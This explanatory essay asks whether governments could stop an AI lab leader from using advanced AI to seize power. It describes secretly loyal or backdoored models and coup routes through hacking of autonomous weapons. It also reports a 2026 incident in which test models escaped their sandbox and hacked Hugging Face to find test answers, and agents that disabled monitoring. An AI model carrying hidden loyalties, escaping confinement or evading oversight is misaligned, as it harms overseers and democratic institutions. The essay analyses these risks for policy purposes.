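# Would state intervention stop AI lab leaders from staging a coup?

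## How a lab leader could seize power, and the objection that the state would step in

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually from inside the armed forces. Political scientists call it an executive coup when a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office one by one. This happened in Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and an authoritarian state by 2020. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have also described the AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI makes it possible for one person or a few people to seize power illegitimately. The leader of such a coup could be a general, a president or the head of a frontier lab, meaning a company or project that builds the most capable AI systems.

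In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss at length how a lab leader could seize power. They see the greatest risk in lab leaders, heads of state and military officials. A common objection to the lab leader case is that the government would supervise, restrict or take over a lab before it grew strong enough to overthrow the state. To judge that objection, we need to know what the lab leader is supposed to be able to do.

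### What advanced AI changes

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and can also run robots and offices, a would-be ruler no longer has to win over the people who used to do that work.

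Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the size of such a workforce. By one estimate, the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ elementary calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems matched the brain in efficiency, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee, so the workforce would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. The world has around 20 million full-time equivalents in research and development. One lab's workforce would therefore equal a quarter of the world's research staff at the low end, and 2,500 times the world's research staff at the high end. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible. The range is too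 wide to be strong evidence by itself, but even the low figure would be an extraordinary number of workers for one person to command.

The argument depends on all this. Davidson and colleagues wrote that the necessary capabilities were far beyond those of AI systems in April 2025, and they made no claim about how many lab leaders would want to seize power. A leader might begin with more modest ambitions, or come to believe that leaving power to others would lead to catastrophe.

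### The three risk factors

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff ask for ethical constraints, but management replies that these would hurt productivity, and the finished system follows any legal instruction. In a military version, the designers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

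Secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy. They distinguish it from a simple backdoor, which produces a fixed misbehaviour in response to a rare input. A secretly loyal system would pursue its principal's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for.

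Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities. This can happen if rising costs leave only one or two labs at the frontier, or if one lab automates its own research and gets well ahead of the others. It can also happen within a lab. Researchers need access to powerful models to do their work, but once AI systems do that work instead, the chief executive may be one of very few people with a reason to use the models. A chief executive could also demand unmonitored use, citing productivity.

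These factors reinforce one another, and a lab leader is well placed to exploit that. AI staff who openly obey the chief executive could build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, with no human engineer to object. Exclusive access to the best models would then help the leader hide those loyalties from outsiders with weaker tools.

### A lab leader's routes and a president's

A lab leader could seize power by military means in three ways. In the most insidious, AI systems secretly loyal to the leader pass the military's security tests, the armed forces deploy them widely, and the systems later follow the leader's orders. This could work even if the lab sold no weapons, because if defence contractors used its models to design their own systems, the models could pass the loyalty on to those systems.

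Hacking does not require the lab to have corrupted anything beforehand. A group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else could break into many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking control of others. Davidson and colleagues argue that an attack on this scale could be feasible if one lab's models had designed most of the weapons in a hurry, because the designs might share software and a few flaws could expose most of them.

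The remaining route, a rapid and secret build-up of force, does not depend on the state having automated its own military. AI systems would design new weapons and robots would make them, so no human workers could raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues consider it risky and less plausible for a chief executive to set out directly to build a private army. They worry more about a company that comes to dominate ordinary industry and converts its factories to make weapons when someone challenges it. In their scenario, state intervention sets off the coup. When the government moves to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robot workforce to make thousands of small drones, which "neutralise" key officials and patrol the capital.

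*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes much the same routes. It follows the scheme of the April 2025 report so closely that it hardly counts as independent support.

A head of state could use some of these methods too, but has the simpler option of insisting, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson saw advantages on both sides. A company has exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. But a president can push for loyal systems openly and claim a legitimate reason at every step, while a lab leader who wants loyal systems in the army has to keep their loyalty hidden.

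Tampering with a model may be hard to hide. Davidson gave the example of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) sitting in storage for five years until somebody invents a better test and runs it on them. Training records might survive, and employees might run their own checks. A general-purpose model would also probably not fly the drones itself. Hundreds of specialised systems would control hundreds of kinds of equipment, contractors would review the designs, and a military that already fears Chinese infiltration would be looking for tampering. Davidson did not know whether a lab could keep control through all of that, and suggested that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, a plotter might judge the risk of getting caught to be too high.

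There is also little precedent. American fruit companies helped bring about coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own products to take over the state it supplied. Davidson attributes this to two obstacles. Weapons have needed soldiers, whom the manufacturer does not command, and several manufacturers would have had to collude. Fully autonomous weapons from a single dominant supplier would remove both obstacles. But governments can influence whether weapons become fully autonomous and whether one supplier dominates, and the historical point is answered only if both happen.

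Filan raised a different reason for a lab leader to hold back. A lab that can train an AI system to hide its goals should worry that the system is hiding goals from the lab too, and someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the country to an AI system. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that already trusted its model enough to release it would not obviously trust it less after adding a hidden loyalty. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would want to deploy the model in the military faster than rivals, and that a real fear of losing control would weigh against doing so.

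### Why a small force can be enough

A lab leader may not need to outgun the whole army, judging by *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others are going to do. Officers mostly want to avoid fighting their own side, and choosing the wrong side is supremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. An officer will therefore defend the government or accept the plotters depending on what he expects the rest of the army to do, and either expectation sustains itself once everyone shares it.

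The plotters therefore have to move the army from expecting the coup to fail to expecting it to succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to the review of the book in Australian Outlook. The plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them, which is why they often seize the radio station. Another tactic, which Davidson described to Filan, is to call the top commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody speaks up, that silence is most of what convinces each commander that the others support the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest want it to lose, as long as they can't find out that they agree with one another.

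Davidson and colleagues cite three cases to show how few people can stage a coup: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. They date the Gabon coup to 1963, but it took place on the night of 17 February 1964, when some 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police seized the presidential palace and pulled President Léon M'ba from bed at gunpoint. Nobody fired a shot. The senior officers stayed at home, and the plotters broadcast statements by radio every half-hour.

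The cases are better evidence for Singh's mechanism than for a forecast about a large democracy. Gabon's whole army had about 600 men, and Dahomey's had about 800 a few years before its 1967 coup, so the small groups of plotters faced small armies. Singh's main example is Ghana, as Anderson (2016) noted. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The Gabon coup also failed, because the plotters had not allowed for a force outside the Gabonese army with its own reasons to act. French paratroopers put M'ba back in office within two days.

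Singh's account implies a further difficulty for a lab leader, because rank matters in these contests. The *Australian Outlook* review reports a high correlation between the seniority of the plotters and their success. Other officers may well believe a general who claims to have the army's support, but the same claim would sound absurd from a technology executive. The lab leader would need to control either enough machines to make the claim true or the channels through which officers learn what is going on. Davidson and colleagues consider the second possibility. If most officers relied on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy simultaneously advise them to support the coup.

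Autonomous weapons could also make the bluff unnecessary. Davidson suggested to Filan that 10 per cent of military AI systems might be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer would quite likely specify inaction to keep the systems from taking sides.

### The objection, step by step

The objection that the state would step in is stronger than it may look at this point, because the lab leader has a lot to hide and needs years of cooperation from buyers, contractors and regulators. It is also more demanding than it sounds. For state intervention to stop the coup, the government must do all of the following:

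1. It must have the legal power to act against the lab, and officials must be willing to use it.
2. It must notice the danger in time, which is difficult if the lab keeps its strongest models to itself.
3. It must act in time, before the lab leader has the means to resist.
4. It must find and undo whatever the lab leader has already done to AI systems, including those that the government has bought and now relies on.
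5. It must not become the new danger, as it might if a president or a few officials inherited the lab leader's exclusive access.

Intervention could fail if any one of these conditions did not hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. All five would then hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation fits determined plotters better than opportunists, and so understates the objection a little. Davidson and colleagues expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they got an easy chance, and a decent prospect of exposure could be enough to deter them even if intervention were uncertain.

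The April 2025 report answers the objection in several places, not in a section of its own. It discusses the pace of antitrust law in a footnote on industrial dominance, and undisclosed models in the section on exclusive access. The danger of a government project comes up in several of the fictional scenarios and again in the recommendations, which advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. The report also urges governments to increase their oversight of frontier labs and to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. It treats state intervention as a defence that governments would have to prepare before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, whereas the objection assumes that the defence will be in place.

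## The case that the government would act first

Governments do not let private bodies own nuclear weapons, and some commentators expect them to treat advanced AI the same way. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this case in March 2026, during a dispute between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Thompson wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison holds, Thompson argued, a lab that insists on its own terms is building a power base to rival the military, and it can either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

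Thompson presents this as a description of how states behave, not an endorsement, and he says current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the US military. Readers disagreed about what he was defending. The journalist Nilay Patel called the column a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as an argument against rule by corporations.

The economist Noah Smith goes further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, predicting that states will make labs submit to their control and also recommending that labs do so. Smith argues that a state could no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. He thinks the chief executive of a lab that alone controlled a superintelligent AI system would in effect rule the world, and that if several labs had such systems,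 their chief executives would be warlords. Smith thinks no state, democratic or otherwise, would allow either outcome. He expects every state to try to take control of frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

This gives the state a motive, but Smith also gives a reason to doubt that it would act in time. He suspects that nobody regulates AI agents as weapons yet because nobody has used them to do something terrible. People did not appreciate how destructive airliners could be until 11 September 2001. A lab leader planning a coup would try not to give that kind of warning.

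Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a national AI project, something like the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, but in 2026 the labs were still private companies and the military was choosing among them as suppliers.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the state semi-nationalises AI before the point of no return. A whistleblower sets off the intervention by telling the press that the leading lab's best model may be misaligned. A joint committee of officials and executives then oversees the lab, and the president transfers much of its rivals' computing power to it. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that this would happen.

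### Control without ownership

Thompson and Smith make the choice sound starker than it is. A government can tighten its hold on a lab one measure at a time, through contracts, security demands and legal orders, without ever owning the company. This is soft nationalisation. Mere duties to report to the government come at the bottom of the ladder, and the steps above them look roughly like this in the United States:

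| Measure | Legal instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set conditions on what the government buys | Procurement contracts, security clearances, cybersecurity clauses | The military's "any lawful use" clause, January 2026 |
| Restrict whom the industry may sell to | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Limits on sales of AI chips to China |
| Shut a lab out of defence work | 10 U.S.C. § 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Two designations of Anthropic, March 2026 |
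| Compel a lab to supply the government | Defense Production Act (1950) | A threat to Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Take a share of the company | Terms attached to grants and loans | A stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, August 2025 |
| Take ownership or direct command | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952, without such an act |

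The last step, seizing a lab, is hard. Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. Some frontier labs are also part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other products depend on the lab's models, so the government would struggle to seize the lab without damaging the rest of the company.

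A government may not need to go that far, because it mostly cares about particular uses of AI, such as weapons and cyber operations, and it can control those without running the whole business. The legal and financial obstacles would probably also shrink if officials came to believe that the survival of the state was at risk. The obvious tool then is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. It is less clear that the Act could force a lab to change the terms on which it offers a model, let alone hand over the model itself.

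### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the US government used or threatened several of these measures against one lab, Anthropic. The undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024. The company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

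Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. Meanwhile, Amodei and an under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed each other draft wording.

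Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic did not agree, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

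Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

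The Department had relied on two different statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. The officials' entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which he wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

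The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk of any person manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In her dissent, she wrote that the law was not aimed at a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

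Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, even though Lin's ruling against the other designation stands.

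### What a plotter would have done differently

The dispute does support part of the objection. A government-wide ban came only three days after the ultimatum, and the government did not first have to work out how Anthropic might cause harm. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of spending time and money examining every use of Claude. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. The events of February 2026 make it less plausible that American officials would be too timid, or too fond of the technology industry, to move against a leading lab.

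But the government only tried to stop doing business with Anthropic. It did not take charge of the lab's computers, inspect its unreleased models or remove Amodei, and it soon found that it still wanted what the lab was making. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for cyber defence. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on it. A supply-chain ban could stop a lab leader from planting loyal AI systems in the army, but not from hacking or secretly building up force.

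Anthropic also refused in public. It explained its objections, offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and lost its government work over a contract clause that a lab leader planning a coup would have accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that plenty of other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break. The Department was therefore selecting suppliers for their willingness to agree, which a plotter could easily fake, though this is no reason to suspect OpenAI of anything.

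Punishing open disagreement may make concealment more attractive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Noahpinion, thought the Department should have just cancelled the contract. He saw its threat to go further as a warning to every company in the country to do business on the government's terms or lose its business. Executives who believed that warning would tell officials less.

Officials considered the risk of hidden tampering. Michael's memorandum warned that Claude could become a black box in hostile hands, with "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the record to explain how such a backdoor would work, or why the Department's own tests before deployment would miss it. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other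 black-box model.

That concession helped Anthropic in court, but it is not very reassuring about AI in general. If all the leading models are equally opaque, the Department may be no better at spotting a secret loyalty in a model from a supplier it likes. A related problem, which the D.C. Circuit majority noticed, is that a lab with no access to a deployed model still shapes the next version in training, and the military can't keep using the old one for ever.

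### Common ground, and a rough estimate

The people who worry most about lab leaders accept much of the case for intervention. Davidson agrees that the state could use its monopoly on force to gain a great deal of control over a lab. Hadshar grants that almost nobody wants a lab leader to seize power, so an intervention would have many potential supporters, including rival executives and much of the lab's own staff.

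Singh's account of coups implies that widespread opposition is not enough to stop one if the opponents cannot tell that they agree. A government has an advantage here because police, courts and regulators can act on standing orders, without each official having to guess what the others will do. But someone has to give them the order while they are still confident that the government will win.

Davidson judges the chance of a coup in the United States, whether by a company or by the president, to be near 10 per cent, and gives the likelihood of new checks as one reason for that figure. The figure does not come from a model, but some invented numbers show how much it might depend on these checks. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough to make a coup possible, and a 50 per cent chance that someone then makes a serious attempt. For the overall risk to be 10 per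 cent, one attempt in four would have to succeed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10). Someone who trusted the state more might expect one attempt in twenty to succeed, which would put the overall risk at 2 per cent.

On those numbers, both people expect the checks to work most of the time, but they disagree about how often the checks would fail. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing American democracy would justify a lot of effort to prevent it. The estimate applies only to the United States. Davidson told Filan that autocracies such as China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, because their rulers have already completed at least half the steps.

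### The staff who could leave

Seizing a lab might destroy what the government wanted from it, which is one reason to doubt that a government would do it. Much of a lab's value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign. Anthropic's Claude, for example, cannot be updated like ordinary software, so improving it means training a new model to replace it. A government that took the weights but lost the staff would have a very good model that slowly went out of date.

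Researchers might well leave if the government took over their lab. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. This is only weak evidence that they would quit, because signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

The argument works best against a government that wants to use the lab. A government that feared a coup would first want to stop the chief executive from using the lab, and it could do that by cutting off the data centres, even if that meant losing the staff. Officials might hesitate if they thought this would give China the lead. Still, a state that believed its survival was at stake would probably accept a worse AI industry.

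The argument also gets weaker as AI takes over the research. If AI systems can design and train their successors, the weights, training code and computers are most of what a government needs, so a lab would still be worth seizing even if its researchers resigned. Seizure becomes more worthwhile at roughly the stage when a coup becomes more feasible.

The same change helps the lab leader, because resignations matter much less to the leader too, and fewer people could tell the government that something is wrong.

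## Whether the government would notice and act in time

One reply to the objection is that the state would act too late. Officials would have to find out what a lab's AI systems can do, decide that its leader is dangerous, and enforce an order while those systems were speeding up the lab's progress. Their success would depend heavily on models that nobody outside the lab has used.

### Models used only inside the lab

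Labs use new models internally before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, defined as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The delay before release is often a few months. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when Davidson and colleagues published their report in April 2025.

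The same delay would matter much more if AI systems took over AI research, because a lab might make years of progress in those months. Davidson and colleagues also think the delays could lengthen, since labs will have safety reasons to hold back models that are very good at hacking or weapons design. Stix and colleagues add a commercial reason, which is that a system able to do the work of researchers, a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, may be worth more inside the lab than on sale. They think labs will likely keep a growing number of systems, including the most capable, for internal use only, possibly without ever releasing them.

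Access to AI models is unequal within a lab too. Employees can often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. A lab may withdraw these versions from ordinary staff as they become more dangerous, but a chief executive could insist on keeping access and on using the model without monitoring.

The chief executive also has a large say in who gets computing power, which affects what a model can do. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent when it had more computing power for each problem. An official who tested a lab's best model with an ordinary amount of computing power might therefore see a much weaker system than the one the chief executive was using.

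### What labs have to tell governments

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that no rule required labs to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. The public still has no general right to know, but California's SB 53 now makes the largest labs tell the state government something in confidence. Most of its duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. As of December 2026, the main rules are these:

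| Rule | In force | What labs must report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None as a matter of routine |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
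| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | A safety report before a model goes on the EU market; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office |
| US federal order of June 2026 | June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary national security assessments |

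California's quarterly summaries come closest to what a government watching for a coup would need. But the lab writes them, and the statutory wording on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets it propose a different "reasonable schedule". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

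SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through mass-casualty weapons, crimes that AI systems commit autonomously, or systems that escape their developers' control. A model that obeys its developer's chief executive and helps him or her seize power has not escaped the developer's control. A lab could probably write an honest summary of its catastrophic risks without mentioning that possibility.

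The other rules also have gaps. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a model that a lab never sells might never need a safety report. The Illinois audits will check whether a lab followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March, still lets the state's new office write further rules.

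Regulators may have more room to act than this suggests. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. California also enacted two laws in September 2026 that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That system still does not give officials their own access to unreleased models.

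The US government commands the forces that a lab leader would have to defeat, but it requires the least of AI labs. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. At the end of September, leading AI executives met Trump to endorse self-regulation. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed requiring labs to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Under a rule like that, officials would learn when a lab was close to automating its research, which is when the danger of a coup would start to rise quickly.

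### Slow cases and fast orders

Even if officials find out that a lab is amassing power, they might fail to stop it, for reasons Davidson and colleagues give in a footnote on industrial dominance. Complex antitrust cases often take many years, and new legislation can too. In the United States a monopoly is legal if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. Lawmakers seldom design powers to target a single company, and the company could challenge such powers in court. A chief executive could also hide the lab's size behind subsidiaries, friends' companies and misleading accounts, or use political influence to delay government action, which is often much easier than starting it.

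The point about single companies looks weaker than it did in 2025. The government banned Anthropic's products within three days of an ultimatum, and the ban took effect while the legal dispute continued. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Officials didn't need a new statute in either case, though neither measure stopped Anthropic from using its own models.

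In the scenario accompanying the footnote, where an attempted break-up provokes the drone attack on officials, the state knows what is happening. Everyone can see that the company has replaced all its employees, taken in trillions of dollars, and built factories and general-purpose robots.

The government's mistake in this story is to threaten the company before it can enforce the threat. The chief executive learns from the break-up suit that the company's independence is ending, but can keep the factories running while the case goes through the courts. If officials feared a coup, they would do better to secure the data centres and factories first and argue about ownership afterwards. But a monopoly complaint might not give them the legal authority to do that, and a chief executive who had broken no law would have a good case against them.

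How much the delay matters depends on how fast the lab is improving. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI systems fully take over AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three years would at recent rates. They compare this to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. It is nine times the recent pace (36 months ÷ 4 months), so each day of delay would cost the government nine days' worth of progress:

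| Step | Time taken | Progress at nine times the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency order, as against Anthropic | 3 days | About 4 weeks |
| An incident report under SB 53 | 15 days | About 4½ months |
| The wait between quarterly summaries | 3 months | 2¼ years |
| An antitrust case | 2 years | 18 years |

The last row is not a forecast, because Davidson's estimate covers only four months, and progress at that pace could well run into limits, such as the supply of chips, long before two years were up. Davidson also puts the chance of slower progress in the first four months at 60 per cent. Drone factories would take time to build, however good the software became. Still, even a much smaller speed-up would make a two-year court case nearly useless against a lab leader who was planning a coup, while an order that took effect within days would be almost as effective as before.

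### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how outsiders learn of trouble inside a lab. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting cyberattacks. It confined the models, one of them unreleased, to an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might have the answers to the test.

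Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and it shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face described the breach publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

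California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluations OpenAI was running. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

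State officials used older powers instead. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). By 6 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation, though he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta already had some leverage over the company because he had approved its restructuring the year before in return for binding security commitments.

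He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The suit came 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is almost exactly four months. Davidson thinks a lab might make three years of progress in four months.

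That comparison is a little unfair to the state. Bonta was building a civil case about an accident, and officials who suspected a coup would presumably not spend four months on a complaint. The incident is better evidence about whether the government would notice a coup than about whether it would act in time, and on noticing it supports the sceptics. The attack was conspicuous, with more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and its victim was outside the company and had the skill to spot it and good reason to complain. OpenAI was also willing to admit what had happened. A lab leader quietly using an internal model to plan a coup might give officials none of these advantages.

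OpenAI did not have a complete view of its own systems either. Boone notes that in early October the company disclosed that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI says that since the break-in it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Better monitoring would help investigators only if the chief executive could not switch it off or delete the records.

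### Who might raise the alarm

A warning would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff in California who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the law. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law also requires labs to have an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to company leaders, which is useful when a manager is careless but not when the chief executive is plotting a coup.

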